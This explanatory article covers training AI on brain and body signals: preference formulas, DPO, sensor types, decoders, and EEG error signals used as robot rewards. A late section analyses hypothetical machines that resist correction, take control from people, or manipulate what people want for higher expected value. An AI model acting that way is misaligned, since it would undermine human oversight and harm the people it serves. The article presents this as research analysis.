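# Brain and body signals as training data for aligning AI

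## How models learn from human feedback, and what brain and body sensors record

AI developers usually teach a model how to behave by showing people its outputs, asking which ones they prefer, and training the model to produce more outputs like those. This practice is a large part of AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people want. In a smaller line of research, experimenters record the brain, eyes, face, heart or skin of someone who is watching a robot, reading a chatbot's answer or looking at a picture. They then train the system on the recording, either instead of the person's stated preference or in addition to it.

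Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is information about a person's judgement that comes from reactions nobody asked them to give. The distinction is not always clear. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* that some systems for reading gestures or facial expressions instruct people to adjust these consciously, which makes the feedback close to explicit.

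### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

The standard procedure for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number for it called a reward, and shifts towards outputs that earn higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model further on selected examples until it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores outputs as people would. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

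The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person has marked as better. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer briskly tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, and the other is warmer and suggests a single practice run. Neither is incorrect, so the label here records a judgement about manner. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth, because people give them under particular instructions and time pressure, two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

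To train on these choices, developers need a rule that connects a choice to a score. Most use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

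If the warm answer has a score of 2 and the brisk one a score of 1, then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the probability that a person prefers the warm answer is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so the reward model has to estimate them. Developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. For each pair, with prompt $x$, chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, training reduces the loss

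$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the warm answer and 1.31 if the person chose the brisk one. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together, and if enough people keep choosing the brisk answer, its score becomes the higher one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this method as logistic regression on score differences, and treats the formula as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss. The single score reflects whatever the annotators responded to, whether accuracy, tone or length.

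The reinforcement learning step then looks for a language model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without drifting far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and an unconstrained language model would soon produce answers unlike them. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

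### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The ideal model is the old model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the ideal model to its probability under the old one, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$.

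$Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the language model's own probabilities before and after training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

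In the example of the two answers, a score gap of 1 at $\beta = 0.5$ now means that training has raised the ratio of the warm answer's probability to the brisk one's to about 7.4 times its value in the original model. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the push is strongest for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a single-turn dialogue. Lambert reports that several later comparisons put DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. He also reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one by more, which may raise the probability of answers that nobody rated. Developers still use DPO widely because it is simple. This simplicity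 matters to small research groups because anyone who can turn recordings into preference pairs can run DPO on them directly. These recordings compete with verdicts from AI models, which are far cheaper than either human raters or people wired to sensors. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for this kind of training now contain such verdicts.

### What each sensor measures

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage changes at the scalp. The voltages come from large groups of neurons firing in sync, so the signal follows brain activity with almost no delay. However, its source in the brain is hard to locate because the tissue between the neurons and the scalp spreads the voltages out. *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, a review of work on neurological disorders, describes this problem as severe.

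Two other methods measure changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood than it uses. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects this change throughout the brain, which is why *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* (Nebe, Reutter and colleagues, 2023) classes it as an indirect measure of brain activity. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) detects the same change with light. Near-infrared light passes through skin and bone, and blood with oxygen absorbs it differently from blood without (Pinti, Tachtsidis and colleagues, 2018, *The present and future use of functional near‐infrared spectroscopy*). A source on the scalp shines the light in, and a detector a few centimetres away picks up what scatters back. The measurement comes from a depth of about half the distance between the two. That distance is usually 30 to 35 mm in adults, which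 gives a depth of under 2 cm, including skin and skull, so fNIRS reaches only the outer layer of the brain. Moving the detector further away would reach deeper, but less light would come back and the signal would be lost in noise.

Blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, and sampling it more often does not remove the delay. *Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy in neurodegenerative disease* reports about 10 readings a second for fNIRS, compared with 1 to 3 for fMRI. Even so, Santaniello and colleagues had to allow for a lag of 5 to 7 seconds between an event and its effect on the fNIRS signal.

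The remaining sensors record signals from the body. Many eye trackers shine infrared light on the eye and calculate the direction of gaze from the reflection on the cornea. *Differences in visual search behavior*, a review of studies of athletes, lists typical portable and desk-mounted models. Heart rate comes from an electrocardiogram. In *Cooperate or not cooperate*, an experiment on joint decisions, the researchers measured the intervals between beats and converted them to beats per minute. Skin-conductance sensors pass a tiny current between two electrodes on the hand to measure sweat-gland activity, a sign of bodily arousal. *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses* separates the slow drift of skin conductance over minutes from the brief jumps that follow a particular event. Only the jumps could give an experimenter information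 about a single model output.

The table compares the six. Four of its sources are new. *Consumer Behaviour through the Eyes of Neurophysiological Measures* reviews recording methods for market research, *Hyperscanning* reviews them for social interaction, and *Multimodal approaches to investigating neural dynamics in cognition and related clinical conditions* covers combining them. The skin-conductance figures come from *Emotion, attention and stress regulation as markers of resilience*, a study of Israeli soldiers.

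| Sensor | What it measures | Delay | Spatial detail | Practical burden | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Under a millisecond | Poor | Electrodes on the head; cheap; movement disturbs it badly | *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy*; *Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy in neurodegenerative disease* |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen in the whole brain | Several seconds | Under 1 mm | Lying in a cold, noisy scanner for a limited time; machines cost over €100,000 | *Consumer Behaviour*; *Multimodal approaches* |
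| fNIRS | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface | 5–7 seconds | About 1 cm | Portable; tolerates movement; skin colour and hair affect accuracy | Santaniello and colleagues; *Hyperscanning*; *Multimodal approaches* |
| Eye tracker | Where the eyes point, and for how long | 17–33 milliseconds between readings | About 0.5° of the visual field | Set-up for each person, repeated when the reading drifts | *Differences in visual search behavior* |
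| Heart-rate sensor | Time between heartbeats | At least one beat | None | Electrodes on both forearms | *Cooperate or not cooperate* |
| Skin-conductance sensor | Sweat-gland activity | 1–4 seconds | None | Two electrodes on the fingers of one hand | *Emotion, attention and stress regulation* |

An eye-tracking error of half a degree is about half a centimetre on a screen 60 cm away, the width of two or three letters. A tracker this accurate can usually identify the word a person is reading but will sometimes select the word next to it. Electrodes inside the skull would offer a better combination of speed and detail than any brain sensor in the table, but they require surgery, and nearly all the work on training AI systems from brain signals uses sensors outside the skull.

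### From a recording to a label

Researchers have to infer preferences from the signals these devices record. An fNIRS headband, for example, measures blood oxygen, so they need to establish which readings go with approval. They do this with a decoder, a model that maps a recorded signal to a label such as "error" or "preferred". To build one, they record people in situations where they already know the right label, then fit a classifier to the recordings.

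Santaniello and colleagues did this with 25 people who watched or steered a simulated robot arm and two simple games. In the watching condition, the software sometimes made the agent start to fail. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of roughly 5 to 7 seconds, reduced each window to a few statistics such as its mean and slope, and trained standard classifiers on them. The classifiers distinguished good from poor performance with an average F1 score of 67%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. With three grades of performance, the score fell to 46%, compared with about 33% for guessing if the grades were equally common. The labels described how well the agent performed, and participants weren't asked to judge each moment, so the classifiers' output is only indirect evidence of what people preferred.

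Because people's brains and heads differ, a decoder trained on one group often does worse on someone new. The usual remedy is calibration, which fits the decoder to a person using labelled recordings from that person. When Santaniello and colleagues took decoders trained on other participants and fine-tuned them on a small sample from the new one, average F1 rose by 17% for the two-grade task and 41% for the three-grade task. However, each new person has to complete a session to collect labelled recordings before their signals are of much use.

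### Three routes into training

The most direct use of a decoder is as a source of reward. In TAMER, an early system that Lambert counts among the forerunners of RLHF, people scored an agent's actions as it went along, and the agent learned from a model of those scores. A decoder can take over the scoring, so that the agent receives a penalty whenever the decoder detects that the person watching noticed a mistake. EEG can detect an error-related potential, a response that follows the perception of a mistake, soon enough to link it to one action. With fNIRS, the signal arrives after the agent has made many more moves, so the experimenter has to spread the penalty over a stretch of behaviour. Santaniello and colleagues have so far built only the decoder; their goal is to use its output to train the agent.

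A recording can also supply the preference label. A person reads two answers, the decoder estimates which one the person liked better, and the pair goes into the training data with that answer as $y_c$. The formulas stay the same. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Kiegeland and colleagues, who used eye-tracking signals to construct a preference dataset for DPO. The formulas can also be used to estimate the effect of decoder mistakes. Suppose a decoder names the wrong answer 30% of the time, at random. A pair on which people would split 73 to 27 then appears in the data as 59 to 41, and the reward model learns a score gap of 0.37 instead of 1. The model still ranks the two answers correctly, and more pairs can make up for the weaker signal. Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. If the decoder responds to how long or how surprising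 an answer is, the reward model will learn to score length or surprise, and more data will only reinforce the error.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used an approach between these two. They kept the explicit labels and gave the reward model, alongside the text, measures of reading behaviour for each word, such as how long a reader first looks at it. They report gains of over 10% in the reward model's accuracy at predicting human preferences. However, the reading measures came from software that predicts eye movements from text, so the underlying recordings are of other people reading other texts.

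The remaining route uses brain recordings without any verdict on which output is better. An encoding model does the reverse of a decoder. It predicts brain activity from a stimulus, or from an AI model's internal features, which are the numbers the AI model computes while processing that stimulus. In the common linear version, the predicted activity at one spot in the brain is a weighted sum of those features. To fit the weights, researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen to a text, and run the same text through the AI model. In brain-tuning, they also change the AI model itself so that its features predict the recordings better. The training signal is then the gap between predicted and measured activity. fMRI suits this purpose despite its delay, because the recording happens once, in advance, and spatial detail matters more than speed.

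Eye-tracking research uses a closely related method. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues cite studies in which a language model learns to handle human gaze data as a side task during training. Those models don't need an eye tracker after training, whereas a decoder that supplies live rewards needs a person to wear the sensor throughout training.

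## Why brain data has been proposed as a training signal

The usual argument for collecting brain data from raters is that a rating, like a written sentence, leaves out most of the mental process that produced it. Someone who marks an answer as better may have hesitated, disliked both answers, or enjoyed the tone while doubting the facts. The training data contains the same mark in every case, but a brain recording might capture some of these differences.

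### The proposals

AI safety researchers have discussed three uses for brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass recorded brain activity to a computer. The first is to improve imitation. Developers already train language models to continue text as a person would, and they could also train a model to predict the person's brain recording, in the hope that it would learn to process sentences in a more human way. The second is to measure approval in debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and training depends on the judge's verdict. A brain recording could add how strongly the judge approved and what else they felt. The third and most ambitious use is in value learning, which means inferring a general description of what people value from what they say and do. Brain data would help rule out descriptions that match people's behaviour but not their values. When these uses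 were proposed, nobody had worked out which signals represent values or how a learning system would use them.

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a two-hour session in which 16 technical researchers and specialists discussed how neurotechnology might help align AI. They sorted the ideas into six groups, one of which used brain interfaces to create a reward signal. In one version, very large numbers of people would wear devices that measure their well-being, and developers would use the measurements in training. In another, an AI system would present actions it might take and treat people's reactions as a live reward. The participants also ranked the groups, and the approaches they expected to help alignment most were the ones they thought least feasible and slowest to develop. A project summary from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports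 work on emerging technologies, proposes training a generative model on human brain data and using it in place of a human evaluator. The summary lists limited access to human data, little funding and a lack of testable hypotheses among the field's problems.

The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) compares brain data with process supervision, in which developers reward a model for the steps it takes as well as for its final answer. Process supervision has improved mathematical reasoning, but good data on steps is tedious and expensive to collect. Brain activity reflects the process behind a decision, so it might supply such data. In one version, a language model would learn to generate hidden "brain tokens" that match a person's brain activity on a hard problem, and would then use them to write its text.

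The most explicit formulas come from Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. Let $B(t)$ be a person's brain activity over time, $A(t)$ their observable actions, and $B^*(t)$ the part of the activity that scanners record. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so $A$ is a projection of $B$. Donoso's hypothesis is that $B^*$ contains elements of $B$ that are missing from $A$. The first method built on it, reinforcement learning from human brain, adds one term to the usual RLHF objective:

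$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) + \alpha B_{\text{val}}(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $B_{\text{val}}$ is a number computed from activity in brain regions associated with reward and value, and $\alpha$ is its weight. Suppose the reward model scores the warm answer from the earlier example 2 and the brisk one 1, while the brain signal is −0.5 for the warm answer and 1 for the brisk one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the warm answer scores higher, 1.75 to 1.5. If $\alpha$ is greater than 2/3, the brisk answer scores higher. Whoever chooses $\alpha$ therefore decides when the brain signal can outweigh people's stated preferences.

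Donoso's other method, chain of thought from human brain, applies the idea to reasoning. A person considers a possible next step $z$ in solving problem $x$, given the reasoning so far, $h$:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,h,z) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(z \mid x,h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x,h)} - \gamma B_{\text{exec}}(x,h,z)\right].$$

$B_{\text{exec}}$ comes from regions involved in cognitive control and counts as evidence that the step is unreliable, so it lowers the reward. If nearly every continuation earns a heavy penalty, the model could go back a step. Scanning sessions are short, and Donoso accepts that signals from short tasks may not carry over to hard problems, which can take people days. Both methods are theoretical proposals that Donoso did not test experimentally.

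### Added information

A signal is worth recording only if it tells developers something that cheaper sources do not. Information theory gives a way to state this. Let $P$ be the person's preference, $S$ the signal, $T$ the text (the prompt and both answers) and $E$ the person's explicit answer. The added information is the mutual information between preference and signal, given the other two:

$$I(P; S \mid T, E) = H(P \mid T, E) - H(P \mid T, E, S).$$

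$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. The formula gives how much uncertainty the recording removes for someone who already knows the text and the person's answer.

An example with invented figures shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose the text gives no clue about which of two answers a person prefers, the person's stated choice matches the real preference 90% of the time, and a brain decoder is right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the person's. The uncertainty about the preference starts at 1 bit. The decoder alone would remove 0.12 bits. The stated choice removes 0.53 bits, and the decoder then removes only another 0.04. Asking the person again instead would remove another 0.21 bits if the errors in the two answers were independent. Recording brain data is therefore better value than asking again only if it costs less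 than about a fifth as much.

AI-written labels are the cheapest alternative to brain data. An AI model writes its label from the text alone, so in principle conditioning on $T$ already covers it. In practice, experimenters have to include a strong AI label in the comparison, or they may credit the brain signal with something that a better reading of the text would have supplied. A commenter on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* argues that a coarse reaction of fear or disgust, perhaps from a watch that measures skin response, might be more trustworthy than AI feedback, especially if it came from many people, and that existing technology is good enough to test this.

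Predicted brain signals do not meet the definition. Donoso allows $B_{\text{val}}$ to be predicted by a model instead of measured. If that model's only input is the text, its output adds no information about this person's preference beyond what the text contains. Yet Lopez-Cardona and colleagues improved a reward model with eye movements predicted by software. This is possible because real reward models do not extract everything from a text, and a predicted signal can bring in patterns from other people's recordings. More ordinary training data might bring the same gain.

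Added information, under this definition, is also hard to demonstrate. Researchers often check a decoder against people's stated preferences. If the stated answer is used to measure $P$, then $P$ and $E$ are identical and the added information is zero, however good the decoder is. Experimenters need another measure of the preference, such as the choice the same person makes after an hour's thought or a week later.

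### What each claim requires

The proposals make several different claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. One claim is that a person produces more data per hour while wearing a sensor. Mineault and colleagues identify two situations in which brain data could be better than behavioural data, when behaviour cannot reveal the information at all and when the recording provides more bits per dollar. For the second, they used a benchmark of 10 bits per second, an estimated ceiling for a wide range of human behaviour (a separate estimate for speech is 39 bits per second). They then collected the best rates reported for brain-computer interfaces, some of which appear below.

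| Recording | Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| EEG with flickering targets | Spelling | 16.86 |
| Implanted electrodes | Decoding speech | 13.33 |
| fMRI | Decoding text | 6.95 |
| EEG | Spelling | 1.31 |
| fNIRS | Choosing among three classes | 0.078 |

The flicker result depends on the person looking at a target that flashes at a known rate, so Mineault and colleagues consider it less relevant to training AI. They also set fMRI aside as a large-scale collection method because of its running costs. The remaining options are electrodes inside the brain or on its surface, and functional ultrasound, which images blood flow. Functional ultrasound has so far reached only 0.087 bits per second, from a very small volume of brain.

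A rate of 10 bits per second is a demanding benchmark for this purpose. A rater who spends a minute choosing between two answers supplies at most 1 bit, or about 0.017 bits per second, and even the fNIRS figure is more than four times that. But the figures in the table count bits about a letter, a word or an intended movement. Bits about what a person thought of an answer could be a tiny fraction of the total. The recordings are also noisy, and Mineault and colleagues recommend collecting at least tens of hours per person, ideally hundreds. Raters can also explain their choices aloud, and ten seconds of speech could rival any headset as a source of information about what they thought.

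Another argument for brain data is that it can carry more detail than a yes or no. A joke might deserve 7 out of 10 for humour, 6 for awkwardness and 4 for approval, and few people can introspect along fifteen such scales at once. A brain recording could separate these reactions if each had a distinct signature that the sensor could detect. Several of the likely regions, such as the insula and the amygdala, lie deep in the brain, which favours fMRI over a cheap headset. A more detailed questionnaire is an alternative. A scale from 1 to 10 is easy to add and can carry up to 3.3 bits, compared with 1 for a yes or no. Richer behavioural data has also improved models without any brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues describe a study in which people judged how similar images were. The researchers trained a model on those judgements, used it to label a much larger set, and fine-tuned vision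 models on the labels. The vision models then learned better from few examples and performed better on unfamiliar images.

Donoso also expects recordings to reduce the work of rating. Judging outputs takes considerable mental effort, and annotators might accept an uncomfortable headset if it let them give fewer or less precise ratings. Some of the brain's valuation responses are automatic, but recording them saves effort only if the useful response occurs without careful reading. A rater who hasn't noticed the flaw in an argument has no reaction to it for a sensor to record. Calibration also takes time, and Donoso's formula keeps the reward model trained on explicit ratings, so people still have to supply them.

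The remaining claim is that brain data reveals values that behaviour hides. Mineault and colleagues list moral judgement, complex emotions, long-term decisions, intuitions that people cannot explain, and mental states that may not match behaviour, such as intent or sycophancy. For brain data to help here, the signal must sometimes differ from the stated answer and be closer to the truth when it does. There is little direct evidence for this. Other researchers have improved speech models by fine-tuning them on fMRI recordings, but Mineault and colleagues found no clear demonstration of a benefit directly relevant to safety. They cite one attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI data from moral decisions, which produced a null result, possibly because there was so little data.

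### Why behaviour does not settle what people want

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a theoretical argument for the claim about hidden values. It models a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions, with the person's biases and mistakes included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, the policy $\pi = p(R)$.

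Even an observer who knows a person's policy $\pi$ perfectly cannot recover their reward function $R$. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore its input and always output $\pi$. Someone who always picks the warm answer may want warmth and choose well, want the opposite and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and act from habit. All three explanations predict every choice correctly. Without further assumptions, whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

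Scientists usually break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and find that simplicity does not break the tie. The habit account is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only two minus signs, so a person's true reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple. A realistic account is longer because it has to specify each bias, including why irrelevant numbers shift the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the right account is short. The claim that realistic accounts are complex is a conjecture, which they argue for but do not prove.

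Observing people's choices isn't enough to work out what they want. Observers also need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are reasonable and which choices are mistakes. Preference training already makes one through the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats people as noisily rational, meaning they usually choose the better option and err at random. But real biases are systematic, so repeated mistakes in the same direction would look like preferences.

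Looking inside the head might replace the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand that only an unlikely pair of tens could beat. Her opponent, Bob, bets with great confidence, and she calls. She would do this if she wanted the money and judged from the odds that she would win, but also if she wanted to flatter Bob by losing and judged from his confidence that he had the tens. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which is true, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. With a human Alice, someone would first have to establish what each pattern of brain activity represents.

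Brain data would narrow the range of possible explanations, but it mostly replaces one assumption with another. To interpret a signal as approval, researchers calibrate a decoder against reported feelings or choices, which requires trusting those reports. They then apply the decoder in cases where they do not trust the reports, assuming that the signal still means the same thing. But if raters sometimes mark up flattering answers against their better judgement, a decoder calibrated on ordinary ratings may have learned to detect an upcoming high rating rather than approval. Inferring a mental state from a brain pattern, known as reverse inference, is uncertain even in laboratory tasks.

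One advantage of the new assumption is that researchers can test parts of it. They can check a decoder in situations where nobody disputes what the person wants, such as a hungry person choosing food, and see whether it also works in others. But measurement can't settle some disputes about what a person wants. A smoker may crave a cigarette and sincerely wish to quit. A perfect recording could show both, but someone would still have to decide which one an AI system should serve.

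### When more data about people makes things worse

Some designs for safe AI depend on the machine being uncertain about what people want. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine pursue the person's goals, but only the person knows them. The machine has a reason to accept correction because correction gives it information about those goals. If it could predict the person accurately, correction would give it no new information, so better brain data could make such a machine less likely to defer. Armstrong and Mindermann make the related point that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

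They also show how a machine could gain by changing what a person wants. Suppose leaving someone alone is worth 10 by the machine's estimate of their preferences. Manipulating them into wanting something very easy to provide is worth 100 if the new want counts as genuine and 9.5 if it doesn't. The machine assigns a 1% probability to the want being genuine, so the expected value of manipulation is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4. Because this is more than 10, the machine manipulates the person. A brain recording taken afterwards might well show that the person is satisfied.

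Neurotechnology may also make AI systems more capable faster than it makes them safer, and its hardware may develop too slowly for it to matter, according to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) reports that pre-training a single model on brain activity takes tens of thousands of hours of recordings, and predicts that using brain data in general AI training will strengthen incentives to collect it outside clinics and laboratories. Donoso calls for stronger consent procedures and protection for freedom of thought because brain recordings, unlike writing or speech, also capture reactions that people never chose to share.

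## Brain responses to errors as a reward for robots and game agents

Researchers used brain recordings to teach robots and simple game agents long before anyone proposed training chatbots on them. These tasks make the idea easier to test, because the experimenter usually knows the right move and can measure how quickly the machine learns it. Someone has to write the reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour, and *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* points out that this can take expert knowledge of the task. A sparse reward, given only when the agent finishes the task, is easier to write, but an agent that moves at random may almost never finish. Extra feedback is useful here because a person watching can often tell much earlier that a robot arm is heading the wrong way.

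### From a noticed mistake to a number

In the usual experiment, a person wears an EEG cap and watches a machine act. When the machine makes what the person sees as a mistake, the EEG shows an error-related potential. Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, found that the difference between the average responses to wrong and right movements had a positive peak at about 300 milliseconds and a negative peak at about 500. Other brain activity obscures any single response, so they passed the recording from 200 to 800 milliseconds after each movement to a decoder. A decoder of this kind estimates $p_t$, the probability that the person perceived the action at time $t$ as a mistake.

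That number then has to change what the agent learns. The common method is reward shaping, which adds a small extra reward or penalty to each step. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use the formula

$$r_{\text{total}}(t) = r_{\text{env}}(t) + \alpha\,(0.5 - p_t),$$

where $r_{\text{env}}$ is the task's own reward and $\alpha$ is the weight of the brain signal. If the decoder gives a 90% probability of a mistake, the bracket equals −0.4, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ the agent loses 0.12. A 10% probability earns it 0.12, and a 50% probability changes nothing.

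Experimenters can also adjust the agent's value estimates. Many agents keep, for each action $a$ in each situation $s$, an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow from taking it, and choose the action with the highest estimate. In Q-learning, a simple method of this kind, the agent updates the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

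Here $s'$ is the situation that the action leads to, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\eta$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If all estimates start at zero and $\eta = 0.1$, a penalty of −1 lowers the estimate for that action to −0.1, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it.

### Teaching a robot where to go

Iturrate and colleagues extended earlier work that had been limited to movement along a line, including a 2010 conference paper on detecting these responses in people watching a robot. Twelve people took part in three experiments, with a cursor on a row of nine squares, a simulated robot arm with 13 possible positions, and a real arm two metres away. Only the person knew where the target was. To calibrate the decoder, each person watched about 350 movements, a fifth of them deliberately wrong, which took 25 minutes on average. The device then started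 from random behaviour and learned by Q-learning. The only reward it received was −1 when the decoder detected an error and +1 when it did not.

The decoder was right about 73% of the time, which was accurate enough for the devices to learn. If it is equally accurate on good and bad moves, and rewards are +1 or −1, a good move receives 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 on average and a bad one −0.46, so the estimates tend to improve over time. In runs of 100 movements, the devices reached their targets more than 12 times on average, compared with about twice for random movement. By the end of a run, the cursor needed 1.2 times as many moves as the shortest route, and the real arm needed about twice as many as the shortest route. The two robot arms also learned to reach targets that had not appeared in the calibration session.

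Eye movements could have made the decoder appear to work, because people follow a moving arm with their eyes and the eyes generate voltages. To check for this, Iturrate and colleagues tested whether the same decoder could distinguish left from right movements, and it did no better than chance. However, the task had only 13 positions and four directions, so the arm faced the same choices repeatedly, which averaged out the decoder's mistakes. Iturrate and colleagues leave open how well the method would scale to harder tasks.

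An error signal can also stop a machine at the moment of a mistake without teaching it anything. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) separates systems that correct an action from systems that adapt their behaviour. The review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* describes an example of correction in which a robot selected targets for drilling and a detected error led the person to redirect it with a hand gesture. The review found 13 studies that met its criteria, all of them in laboratories. As an example of adaptation, *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used error signals to teach a robot which action went with which human gesture. The decoder reached 91% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct actions, with seven people in simulation, and the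 test was then repeated on a real robot.

### Learning from fewer judgements

Training a decoder requires recordings of known mistakes, but someone who already knows every mistake in a task hardly needs a human observer to teach the task. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by calibrating the decoder on one game and using it on another. Five people watched an agent play three simple games. In one of them, Catch, the agent moves a cart under a falling egg, so the best move is obvious. A decoder trained on Catch detected errors in a maze with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for a decoder trained on the maze itself. AUC is the probability that a decoder gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct move, so guessing scores 0.5. A decoder trained on the third game, Wobble,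 reached only 0.69, so the choice of calibration task matters.

Xu and colleagues first had a person judge every step, and penalized the maze agent whenever the decoder found an error. This took about 2,070 judgements per person, or about 52 minutes of watching at one move every 1.5 seconds. In their improved method, the person watched only 10 or 20 complete games before training began. Xu and colleagues used these recordings to estimate how the person would value each move, allowing for errors by both the person and the decoder, and gave the agent an extra reward based on that estimate. With 20 games, the number of judgements fell by 76%, to about 506. The agent learned 2.25 times as fast as one without brain data.

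The weight of the extra reward in episode $e$ was $3e^{-e/80}$, so it started at 3, fell to 1.1 after 80 episodes and was about 0.15 after 240. The brain signal helped the agent find the exit sooner, and the agent then learned mainly from the game's own reward. This is a good design when the game has a correct reward. It would not work for a task where only the person's judgement defines success, because no reward would remain after the brain signal faded.

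Xu and colleagues also claim that error signals are more accurate than explicit feedback. They asked online workers to press one key for a correct move in a maze and another for a wrong one, and excluded trials in which workers responded to fewer than half of the moves. In the remaining trials, workers identified 53% of wrong moves at 1.5 seconds per move and 22% at half a second. But these workers were anonymous and many were inattentive, while the EEG participants were volunteers in a laboratory, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the type of feedback from that of motivation. A fair test would collect both types of feedback from the same people.

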